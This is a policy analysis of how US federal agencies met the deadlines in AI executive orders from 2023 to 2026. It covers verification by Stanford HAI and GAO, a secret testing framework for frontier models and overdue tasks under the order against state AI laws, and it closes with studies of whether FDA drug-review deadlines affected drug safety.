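Nearly a fifth of the order's deadlines fell within 90 days and 94% within a year. Ten fell before the end of 2023, and the largest group fell between day 91 and day 180. A few formed a chain, each depending on the one before. Commerce had 240 days to report on ways of labeling AI-generated content, then 180 days to write guidance, after which OMB had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own material. The last step could have come as late as June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

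The other 42 requirements had no deadline. Most were "ongoing", Stanford's term for requirements that called for regular or continuous action rather than one product. A few were "open-ended", meaning that they called for a product but set no date. Many of the 42 used soft verbs such as "consider" and "prioritize".

Deadlines were most common in the areas that seem to have worried the White House most. In the section on safety, 90% of the requirements had a deadline, compared with 64% in the section on civil rights and half in those on workers and privacy. More than 50 federal bodies had to lead at least one task, but the Executive Office of the President (25) and the Commerce Department (24) together had about a third of the tasks. The most common subject was hiring AI specialists into the government, with 21 requirements. This made the work awkward to schedule, because agencies needed those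 specialists to carry out many of the other tasks.

### Checking the White House's claims

At the 90-day mark, the White House announced that agencies had met every deadline so far. Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* reported that some agencies had delivered early. The White House fact sheet listed 29 completed actions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) matched these to 31 requirements in the tracker, 21 of which had been due by then.

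For each of the 21, the researchers looked for evidence other than the fact sheet, such as an official document, an agency announcement or independent reporting. They verified that 11 (52%) had been fully implemented. They classed eight more as "in progress", a category that covered partial completion, unclear progress and tasks that needed continuing work. They found no conclusive evidence for the remaining two. They could not confirm, for example, that the Transportation Department had set up a new working group on AI, because they found that claim only in the fact sheet.

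Stanford HAI combined the first two categories and reported a 90% success rate. That is generous, since the White House had claimed completion, not just progress. But a task that requires continuing work can never be fully complete, so 52% is best read as a minimum. The researchers also found early progress on eight requirements missing from the fact sheet.

Another 48 deadlines fell in the next 90 days. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports that 49 of 69 tasks (71%) were publicly verified as complete at day 180. The 69 are more likely all the tasks due by then (21 plus 48) than those the White House had claimed as complete, which is how Stanford HAI describes them, because the tracker records no White House statement on at least four tasks due by that date.

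The order's sections on safety, innovation, workers and civil rights contained 42 tasks due by day 180. Stanford HAI's tracker, last updated in June 2024, lists 27 of these as implemented, eight as in progress and seven as not verifiably implemented. None of the seven was in the safety section. Five concerned immigration, and in three of those the State Department only had to "consider" a step, such as starting a rulemaking for foreign scholars. An outsider can hardly verify that a department has considered something, so these three verdicts may reflect the order's wording more than the department's performance.

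The individual verdicts involve a good deal of judgment, and some are lenient. The order required the Labor Department to publish best practices for employers, including on the risk of AI displacing workers. Stanford HAI counted a set of questions and answers for federal contractors as meeting this requirement, while noting that it did not mention displacement. The researchers also confirmed a health department task force partly through their own dealings with the department, which the public could not check. Other verdicts are strict. The researchers left a guide to American visas for AI experts "in progress" because the order required several languages and the web page had no apparent way to switch between them. These choices probably roughly cancel out, but they could easily move the total by a few percentage points.

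The tracker's dates give some idea of punctuality, which it does not score. The Energy Department opened a new technology office more than four months early, and the patent office published guidance on AI-assisted inventions two weeks early. A Labor Department request for public input appeared one day late and housing guidance five days late. Many of the other products came out on April 29, 2024, the Monday after a Saturday deadline. These delays are much shorter than the average of 386 days that Gersen and O'Connell found for rules with statutory deadlines. The comparison favors the order because few of its tasks required a full rulemaking, but agencies were plainly trying to meet the deadlines.

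The White House issued another fact sheet on October 30, 2024, the order's first anniversary. Stanford HAI published its task-by-task checks only at day 90 and day 180, and the tracker's assessments stop in June, before a large batch of deadlines on July 26. The government's one-year claims therefore lack the kind of check that showed how accurate its earlier claims were.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a narrower review, examined 13 requirements on management and hiring that were due by the end of March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. GAO read internal documents and interviewed officials, so it could confirm work that outsiders couldn't see. This is good evidence that, in at least some cases, agencies did the work rather than merely announcing it. But GAO picked tasks with clear deliverables, and they mostly concerned how the government organized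 and staffed itself. The result doesn't show that agencies also completed tasks that depended on companies or had vaguer goals.

### The agencies' compliance plans

The order also led to a second set of deadlines, in OMB's 2024 Memorandum M-24-10 on how agencies should manage their own use of AI. The memorandum required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and to publish either a compliance plan or a statement that it did not use AI covered by the memorandum.

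Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examined the results at 266 agencies, using public information up to October 20, 2024. FedScoop reported that the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, commissioned the paper.

According to the paper, 19 of the 24 major agencies posted their plans by the deadline, and the other five did so within several weeks. Among 11 other large independent agencies, three were on time, three were weeks late and five had published nothing. In total, 22 of the 35 agencies (63%) met the deadline and 30 (86%) had complied by late October. An extension of several weeks would have been enough for all the major agencies to comply on time.

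Stanford HAI contrasts the 86% with the 12% of agencies that published plans under Executive Order 13859. Agencies did improve, but by less than this comparison suggests, because the 86% covers only the 35 largest agencies, which have the most staff and get the most attention. Across the whole government, 55 agencies published a plan or a statement, and 80 of the 266 named a chief AI officer on an official website. Some small agencies may have had little to report.

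Agencies with plans did not always have the means to carry them out. Of the named AI officers, 89% already had another main job, such as chief information officer, and only one agency hired its officer from outside the government. In their budget requests for 2025, 65% of agencies asked for no money specifically for AI. The others asked for an average of $270,000 to run the AI officer's office, excluding the Defense Department, which proposed $435 million for its own. Two-thirds of the 42 agencies that filed full plans named barriers to using AI responsibly, most commonly a lack of resources, staff and technical infrastructure.

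The plans were also vaguer about safeguards than about organization. Almost nine in ten mentioned an internal body to govern AI, and 60% reported work on internal guidance for generative AI. Only a third specified safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and about a fifth explained how those safeguards worked.

### What the order got from frontier developers

Agencies could complete most of the order's tasks inside the government. A smaller number concerned frontier developers, whose models the order called "dual-use foundation models".

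| Task | Due | Public evidence by June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Require developers to report on training, security and safety tests | January 28, 2024 | Officials' statements that reporting had begun; no company names |
| Require owners of very large computing clusters to report them | January 28, 2024 | Brief official statements only |
| Propose a rule on foreign customers who train large models in American clouds | January 28, 2024 | Proposed rule, published January 29 |
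| Report to the president on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | April 27, 2024 | Selected findings in April, the report itself in June |
| Write guidelines for safe development | July 26, 2024 | Drafts for public comment |
| Write guidelines for testing models by trying to make them misbehave | July 26, 2024 | Statements that work was under way |

The first of these was the order's strongest demand on private companies. Biden needed a statute to back it and used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president certain powers over industry for national defense. Any company developing such a model, or showing an intent to, would have to tell the Commerce Department about its training runs and how it protected them. It would also have to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how it secured them, and the results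 of its safety tests. Until official guidelines for those tests existed, companies would have to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

Commerce was supposed to define which models and clusters the duty covered, but had no deadline. Until it did, the order applied the duty to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. For clusters, the default threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take just under 12 days to reach the general threshold for a model.

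Two days before the deadline, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a public event that the department was using the act to survey companies, which would have to report "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. The White House declared the task complete three days later. Stanford HAI marked it as in progress because Commerce had not revealed which companies had to comply and the task required ongoing data collection and review. Stanford HAI's researchers also noted resistance from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress. By the end of May, the researchers had found no further conclusive evidence.

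The evidence for the cluster reports was even weaker. Raimondo's remarks did not explicitly mention clusters, so outsiders had only the White House fact sheet and social media posts from Commerce that used the same wording.

Commerce probably did collect something. A cabinet secretary described the survey in public, and affected companies could have contradicted her if it did not exist. But nobody outside the government could tell how many companies replied, whether their answers were complete, or whether any official acted on them. Stanford HAI accepted that national security and cybersecurity can justify some secrecy, which seems right for test results on biological weapons or for how a company guards its model weights. Publishing the number of companies that reported, however, seems unlikely to have caused harm.

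The order asked the Department of Homeland Security for a report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with recommendations on how the government should regulate or oversee risky models, including what safety evaluations it should require. In April 2024 the department gave the report to the president but published only selected findings, and Stanford HAI marked the task as implemented on that basis. The department released the full report in June.

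The testing guidelines were not yet due when the tracker stopped. By then the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency responsible for them, had released drafts on managing the risks of generative AI and on developing it securely. Two days after Biden signed the order, Commerce also announced a U.S. AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and it named the institute's leaders in February 2024. Companies therefore had to report their test results for at least several months before the government finished its guidance on how to test.

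### Why this order did better than its predecessors

Stanford HAI gives several reasons for the improvement. The 2023 order defined its tasks more clearly than the earlier orders and was more specific about who had to do them, by when, and how to report. The White House and the agencies assigned more senior people and resources to the work. Congress also applied pressure after the 2022 study and its press coverage, holding hearings and asking agencies for regular updates. Stanford HAI is partly crediting its own work, so its explanation warrants some caution, but the sequence of events is consistent with it.

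The White House also issued public fact sheets close to days 90, 150, 180, 270 and 365. If an agency had missed a deadline, the next fact sheet would have had a visible gap, or the White House would have had to make a claim that researchers were about to check. NIST listed its own tasks and deadlines on a web page. This public reporting gave agencies a regular reason to finish their work.

Agencies also had a head start on some tasks. When the order came out, Stanford HAI suggested that the short deadlines might reflect work already under way. The order's request for a research computing pilot, for example, built on the recommendations of an existing task force, and the National Science Foundation launched the pilot four days before the deadline. If officials choose dates partly because they know what is nearly ready, a high completion rate reflects good planning as much as fast work, and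 another president could not get the same rate simply by copying the deadlines into an order on a new subject.

How late in a term a president signed an order probably mattered too. Trump signed Executive Orders 13960 and 13984 in his last two months in office, so most of the work fell to the Biden administration. Biden had nearly 15 months left in office after signing his own AI order and more than three and a half years after signing Executive Order 14028. Stanford HAI suggested that the short deadlines in Biden's AI order may have been an attempt to get as much as possible done before his term ended.

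The early deadlines were mostly for the easier tasks. In the first 180 days, agencies had to hold meetings, ask for comments, write reports and propose rules. The harder steps came later. For example, Homeland Security had 180 days to put AI risk guidance into its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure such as power grids, and it published them a day early. The White House then had 240 days to coordinate steps toward making those guidelines mandatory. That deadline fell in late December 2024, about four weeks before Biden left office.

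## What agencies delivered under the AI orders of 2025 and 2026

When the AI orders of Donald Trump's second term told agencies to write a document or set up an office, the agencies usually did so within a few weeks of the deadline. They were much slower when a task depended on a disputed legal claim. Of 11 tasks with deadlines that outsiders can follow, agencies completed three on time and in public and three late, and another three were months overdue by the summer of 2026. The remaining two make up a framework for testing frontier models, which the White House says it finished on time but has not published.

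### The first orders of 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order. The order's text, as reprinted on CustomsMobile, contains two deadlines. One gave OMB 60 days, until March 24, to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. One of the memoranda, M-24-10, had led to the compliance plans of 2024. OMB dated the replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, April 3, ten days late.

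The order gave the president's advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days, until July 22, to submit an action plan to the president. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23. The advisers probably met the deadline, since the order did not require the plan to be published.

The same order required the advisers to review "immediately" everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to identify anything that conflicted with the new policy. This review may have mattered more than the memoranda, but it had no due date and the advisers did not have to publish anything, so an outsider can hardly tell whether they finished.

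On July 23 Trump also signed Executive Order 14319, on "woke AI" in government procurement. The order required agencies to buy only large language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and gave OMB 120 days, until November 20, to issue guidance. OMB issued the guidance, M-26-04, on December 11, three weeks late. A shutdown had closed much of the government for 43 days of that period.

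Three more orders from 2025 set deadlines but promote AI rather than oversee it, so the count below leaves them out. One, on data centers, gave the EPA 180 days to write guidance on reusing contaminated land. Another gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program for exporting packages of American chips, models and applications. The third launched the Genesis Mission, a plan to speed up science with AI. It gave the Energy Department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to "seek to demonstrate" an early version of a research platform, so the department could meet the second deadline even if its attempt failed.

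### The order against state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, to discourage states from regulating AI until Congress passes a national standard. It gave the Justice Department 30 days to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), the department created the task force on January 9, a day early.

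Three other products were due on March 11, 2026:

- The Commerce Department had to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones.
- Commerce also had to issue a policy notice making states with such laws ineligible for some of the money in a federal broadband program.
- The FTC had to issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs".

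On April 24, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that agencies had not completed or announced any of the three. White House spokesperson Liz Huston replied that the administration had "implemented many bold and successful policy initiatives". An unnamed official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months, and the FTC's head of public affairs wrote that the agency's statement would come out "very soon". Commerce did not respond. No one who replied explained the delay or gave a new date.

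The order's design made delay more likely. The broadband notice had to exclude the states whose laws the evaluation identified, but the notice and the evaluation were due on the same day. The FCC's 90-day deadline for opening its proceeding on AI disclosure also depended on the evaluation. Because the evaluation was missing, the FCC had no deadline and the broadband office had no list of states to exclude.

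The Justice Department acted without waiting for the list. On April 9 the AI company xAI sued Colorado to block its AI law, and two weeks later the department joined the case against the state. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement fully. State lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement. This is a real result for a task that agencies could have completed with a memo and a list of names. However, WLF points out that the department relied on a private company to sue and would have a harder time with its own cases.

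One product that did appear had no deadline. The order told two White House advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress for a national AI law that would override conflicting state laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) dates the result to March 20, nine days after the three missing products were due. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes it as a set of nonbinding recommendations on child safety, free speech and workforce readiness as well as state laws. The framework is four pages long, and Axios called it more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

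The FTC acted next, proposing a policy statement on July 1, almost ten weeks after the "very soon" remark and 16 weeks after the deadline (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, 2026). The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to publish the proposal and took comments until July 31. Under the proposal, a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its AI's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological goals. The FTC gives Colorado's law as an example of a state law that could conflict with federal law, though the court had already blocked it. The order asked for a policy statement, but the FTC appears to have issued only the proposal.

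Commerce had published neither of its products by June 22, according to WLF. On June 30, Arielle Roth, the head of its telecommunications agency, told a House subcommittee that guidance on about $20 billion of delayed broadband money would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the agency had a new policy notice by September 4 and that state officials had mixed feelings about it. The notice would complete the task only if it excludes states with onerous AI laws, and it is unclear whether it does.

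### The cybersecurity tasks in Executive Order 14409

By the Congressional Research Service's count, the June 2026 order on frontier models contains eight dated tasks. A ninth, on prosecuting cybercrime that involves AI, has no date. Five were due on July 2:

- The Committee on National Security Systems had to prioritize the cybersecurity of national security systems.
- The Defense Department had to do the same for its own systems.
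- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and extend cyber defense tools to states, local authorities and critical infrastructure.
- The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
- OMB had to identify grant money for research on finding vulnerabilities with AI.

The other three were due on August 1:

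- The National Security Agency (NSA) had to lead work on a classified benchmark and on a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models.
- The Treasury had to lead work on a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models.
- The Office of Personnel Management had to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on June 10, 22 days before its deadline. This was a few days later than its acting director, Nick Andersen, had promised. Two days after Trump signed the order, he said that a directive to implement it would come out that week, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026). The directive requires civilian agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them put off lower-risk ones. It improves and combines two earlier directives,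 from 2019 and 2021, and CISA can hardly have written it in eight days, so the work was probably nearly finished when the order set the deadline. The directive covers only part of the task, since the order also called for CISA to extend its tools to states and critical infrastructure.

The Treasury's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, was 12 days late. The White House announced it on July 14, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It collects reports of software flaws found with AI tools, checks them and decides which flaws need fixing first. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that officials had worked with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on a platform to receive the reports and planned to use Anthropic's Mythos and other closed models to look for flaws.

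The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritize vulnerabilities. The Treasury may therefore have formed it some days earlier, perhaps even on time. The announcement does not give the number of reports received or flaws fixed. The White House also said that the government used existing authorities and resources, as expected given that there was no budget request for the clearinghouse.

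The count below leaves out the tasks for the national security committee, the Defense Department, OMB and the personnel office. Those tasks call only for prioritizing, identifying or expanding something, which an agency can do without publishing a document.

### The unpublished framework for frontier models

The two remaining tasks, on the benchmark and the voluntary framework, are the order's main provisions for overseeing frontier developers. The classified benchmark, rather than the order itself, is supposed to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether each model is covered, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The developer of a covered model can then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before release.

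The order gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that has tested AI models since the Biden administration. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the center had recently announced new testing agreements but was told to take the announcement down while the White House was working on the order. The NSA, which took the lead instead, is an intelligence agency and publishes its work much less often than the center does.

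On Monday, August 3, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline" of Saturday, August 1, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the framework was final but gave no details of its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they and Meta had not yet seen the details of the final version before a White House meeting on Tuesday, August 4.

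Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from people whom officials briefed around that meeting. Drawing on their accounts, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. During the government's review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access to it and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions.

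The White House kept the text of its AI testing framework private through the autumn. By September 9, a coalition from the left and the right was calling for its publication (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). On September 10, CBS News reported that it was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, two Democratic senators asked officials how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). In November, The Information ran the headline *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

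Some of this secrecy follows from the order, which provides for a classified benchmark and threshold. There is a reasonable case for classifying them, since a published cyber benchmark could show attackers which abilities the government worries about and let developers train their models to score well on it. But the order doesn't classify the framework. When Axios raised this, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework is supposed to set out rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, and it's hard to see how publishing those would help an attacker.

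Secrecy also puts some companies at a disadvantage. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Stan adds that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A smaller company training a large model cannot easily decide whether to join a scheme it has not read. It also cannot check whether its larger competitors obtained favorable terms when they commented on the draft. By contrast, NIST released its draft testing guidelines under Biden's order for public comment.

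### Why neither "met" nor "missed" fits

The claim that officials met the August 1 deadline rests on the White House's word. The framework clearly exists, because several people described it to reporters, but none of their accounts shows that officials had a finished text by that date. It is also unclear how complete the text was. The framework is meant to help developers work out whether a model will count as covered, and it can't do this well without defining its main terms. The classified threshold may make up for any missing definitions, but officials share it only with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

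Saying the agencies missed the deadline would also be misleading. The order required them to develop a framework, not to publish it, and they had something to show companies three days after the due date. Even if they needed the weekend to finish it, the delay would be trivial by the standards of federal deadlines.

People outside the government have confirmed that the framework exists, but only the White House vouches for its date. Outsiders know some of its contents from unnamed sources and none from the text. In August, the White House would not say when companies would start to follow it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody had yet explained, among other things, which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

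For oversight, the scheme's contents and use matter far more than its date. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to join, if the criteria for covered models were narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks. The exclusion of open models suggests that the criteria are fairly narrow. Without the text or a list of participants, outsiders can't tell whether major developers have joined or whether the review is long enough. Participation may be less voluntary than it sounds, since the government forced Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model in June.

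### Deadlines in the national security memorandum

On June 5, 2026, three days after Executive Order 14409, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Axios found four deadlines in it:

- The Defense Department had about three months to update its directive on autonomy in weapon systems.
- National security agencies had 120 days, until early October, to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.
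- They also had until October to create a partnership with frontier developers for sharing threat intelligence and for attacking AI systems jointly to find their weaknesses.
- Standard methods for testing national security AI systems were due in October as well.

The government could learn a good deal about frontier models from the testing methods and the partnership, but agencies can complete both in secret. The weapons directive is the easiest to check, because the Defense Department published the existing version. The count excludes these four tasks and the order of September 29, 2026, which accompanied an accord between the White House and AI companies.

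### Counting the outcomes

| Order | Task | Due | Delivered | Public? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14179 | Revised OMB memoranda | March 24, 2025 | April 3, 2025 | Yes | Late |
| 14179 | AI Action Plan | July 22, 2025 | Published July 23, 2025 | Yes | On time |
| 14319 | Guidance on "woke AI" | November 20, 2025 | December 11, 2025 | Yes | Late |
| 14365 | Task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | January 9, 2026 | Yes | On time |
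| 14365 | Evaluation of state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Not by June 22, 2026 | No | Overdue |
| 14365 | Broadband notice with AI condition | March 11, 2026 | Not by June 22, 2026; a notice by September 4, condition unclear | Unclear | Overdue |
| 14365 | FTC policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposal only, July 1, 2026 | Proposal only | Overdue |
| 14365 | FCC proceeding | 90 days after the evaluation | Not started by June 22, 2026 | No | Not yet due |
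| 14409 | CISA directive | July 2, 2026 | June 10, 2026 | Yes | On time |
| 14409 | Vulnerability clearinghouse | July 2, 2026 | Announced July 14, 2026 | Its existence, not its results | Late |
| 14409 | Benchmark and early-access framework | August 1, 2026 | By the deadline, according to the White House | No | Withheld |
| 14409 | Framework for disclosing models | August 1, 2026 | By the deadline, according to the White House | No | Withheld |

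Of the five ways a dated task can end, the 11 tasks that have fallen due divide as follows:

1. On time and in public: three.
2. Delivered but withheld: two, on the government's word.
3. Late: three.
4. Not delivered: three so far, although the broadband notice may belong under "late".
5. Cancelled: none, as one would expect while the president who set the deadlines is still in office.

Several of these entries could reasonably be classified differently. The Action Plan would be a day late if judged by its publication date. The CISA directive covers only part of its task. The two withheld tasks appear to have led to one framework, and the official who described it did not mention the benchmark separately.

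Outsiders can see a finished product for six of the 11 tasks, or 55%. That is lower than the 71% that Stanford HAI could confirm at day 180 of Biden's 2023 order. But 11 tasks are too few for a firm comparison, and Biden's order had many more small administrative tasks. The count also leaves out most tasks that are hard to see from outside, which probably makes the record look more open than it is.

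The three late products arrived between ten days and three weeks after their deadlines, which a holiday, a shutdown or a slow signature could explain. The three overdue products were still missing in late June, more than three months after their deadlines. No delay fell between three weeks and three months, which suggests that the long delays have a different cause.

### Legal authority and paperwork

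All three overdue tasks come from the order against state laws, and each requires an agency to take a legal position that somebody will challenge. Commerce has to decide which state laws might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The broadband notice puts a new condition on money Congress has already provided. The FTC has to explain how a general ban on deception that doesn't mention AI can override a state's law. In April, Axios described these as tough assignments on a tight timeline for agencies that want their policies to survive in court.

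The FTC's task shows the difficulty most clearly. TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, wrote to the agency in March that its earlier policy statements, such as the 1983 statement on deception, had summed up settled law. There was no settled law on AI, because apparently none of the agency's consumer protection cases about AI had led to a ruling on the merits. TechFreedom argued that a statement on when federal law overrides state law would in effect be an interpretive rule. When the FTC did publish a proposal, a group of State Attorneys General (2026) replied that it was based on a misunderstanding of how AI models work and gave the false impression that state and federal AI laws cannot coexist. The attorneys general are the most likely to sue over a final version, so the FTC had good reason to take comments first, even though that made the statement even later.

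The tasks that agencies finished did not require them to make new legal claims. The Justice Department can assign lawyers to a task force at any time, and OMB regularly instructs other agencies. The Treasury's clearinghouse and the framework for frontier models both depend on companies' voluntary cooperation.

CISA's directive does have legal force, but it binds only federal agencies, and CISA had issued such directives for years under a power that Congress gave it. What matters therefore seems to be whether an agency's authority is established or disputed, not whether its product is binding. An agency can issue a binding document in days if nobody doubts its power to do so.

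The products may also be missing because the White House stopped pressing Commerce and the FTC for them. WLF believes that the administration changed its strategy in March and began to rely on Congress to override state laws, which would have made the agencies' work less necessary. Both explanations could be true, since legally risky work is easy for the White House to put off. But the FTC's proposal in July is some evidence that the effort had slowed rather than ended.

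## Whether deadlines lower the quality of the work

Deadlines probably lower the quality of some government decisions, but the evidence comes from drug approvals and patents, and part of it is disputed. The reviews of the AI orders recorded whether agencies finished each document and whether outsiders could see it. They didn't assess the documents' quality, so any estimate of how haste affects AI guidance has to rely on evidence from other fields.

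A deadline can lower the quality of work in three ways. Officials may do less analysis, they may shorten or skip outside comment, or they may have enough time but leave many decisions until just before the due date and rush them. None of this happens if the deadline allows more time than the work would otherwise take. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) compares this to a dean who limits professors to 30 minutes per term paper. The limit doesn't affect a professor who needs 15 minutes, but may greatly affect one who needs an hour. By the same logic, the 30-day deadline for CISA's June 2026 directive probably did little harm, since CISA had probably almost finished the directive when the president set the date.

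### Drug approvals just before the deadline

The best-measured case is the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. In the two decades before 1992 the FDA faced no time limit, and critics complained that it was too slow. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which gave the agency fees from drug companies to pay for more staff. In exchange, the FDA had to review nine in ten applications on time. The limit was six months for "priority" drugs, which improve significantly on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest, cut to 10 months in 1997. Missing these targets could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees.

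Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that approvals clustered before these deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. FDA staff challenged the finding in the same journal that year. The 2012 paper, by Carpenter and a different team, covers a longer period.

In the first half of that paper, Carpenter and colleagues studied the timing of the FDA's approval of 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that the agency would approve a drug it had not yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month limit, this chance was eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992 there was no peak at six months. For standard drugs the peak came in month 12, and when Congress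 shortened the limit to 10 months, the peak moved to month 10. It is hard to see what else could have moved it.

The second half asks whether the late approvals were worse. For 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, the researchers compared those approved in the last two months before the deadline with all the others. They allowed for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year. For drugs approved just before the deadline:

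- the odds of a new boxed warning, a prominent notice of a serious risk on the label, were 3.3 times as high;
- the odds of withdrawal from the market for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high;
- the FDA and the companies issued roughly 70% more safety alerts;
- the odds that a company stopped selling some form of the drug were 1.5 times as high, a difference small enough to be chance.

These figures are very imprecise because withdrawals and new warnings are rare. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true figure for withdrawals could be anywhere from about 1.5 to more than 30.

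A more serious problem is that reviewers presumably take longer over drugs they have doubts about. If so, the drugs approved near the deadline may have been riskier from the start, and the FDA might have approved them with the same problems even if it had had six more months. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by matching each late approval with similar drugs approved at other times, and by comparing the late approvals with drugs at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed. The results held up. But matching can only account for characteristics that appear in the data, which don't include a reviewer's private doubts. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out such explanations.

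They suspect that the harm occurs at the end of a review, when the FDA settles the label, which tells doctors how to use the drug and when not to. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about a rush to finish labels as the deadline approached. On this account, the agency mostly approves the right drugs but writes their labels too quickly.

### The FDA's rebuttal

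FDA staff members Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also responded to the 2012 paper. They argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data contain several clear errors and that the analysis leaves out obvious confounding variables, other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. When they corrected the data and added those variables, the link between time pressure and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

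Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues (2017), in a second FDA analysis, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings*, used the agency's internal database to study 219 drugs that companies submitted from November 1997 and put on the market before the end of 2009. By mid-2016, the FDA had added boxed warnings to 30 of the drugs, and 11 had been withdrawn for safety reasons. The timing of the review did not predict either outcome. The best predictors were a boxed warning at approval and priority status, each associated with more than triple the odds of a later warning.

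The FDA has an interest in this result, as Carpenter has in defending his earlier one. With only 11 withdrawals among 219 drugs, correcting data errors that put two or three drugs on the wrong side of a deadline could change the result. But the small number of withdrawals also weakens the FDA's own case, because a study with so few events can easily miss a real effect.

A third group, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), studied nearly the same period and found a smaller effect. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted 123 later safety events, mostly boxed warnings and official safety communications. Products approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the event rate of other products, with a plausible range from 1.2 to 3.1.

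The same study found that products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, so speed itself was not the danger. The fast reviews may have been the easy cases, but by the same reasoning the reviews that ran up to the deadline may have been the hard ones, which is the objection already raised to Carpenter's result.

| Study | Products | Result for approvals near a deadline |
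|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 drugs approved 1993–2007 | Odds of a new boxed warning 3.3 times as high, of withdrawal 6.9 times |
| Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli | Corrected version of the 2012 data | No robust or significant link |
| Schick, Miller and colleagues | 219 drugs submitted from November 1997 | No link with warnings or withdrawals |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 products approved 2001–2010 | 1.9 times the rate of safety events |

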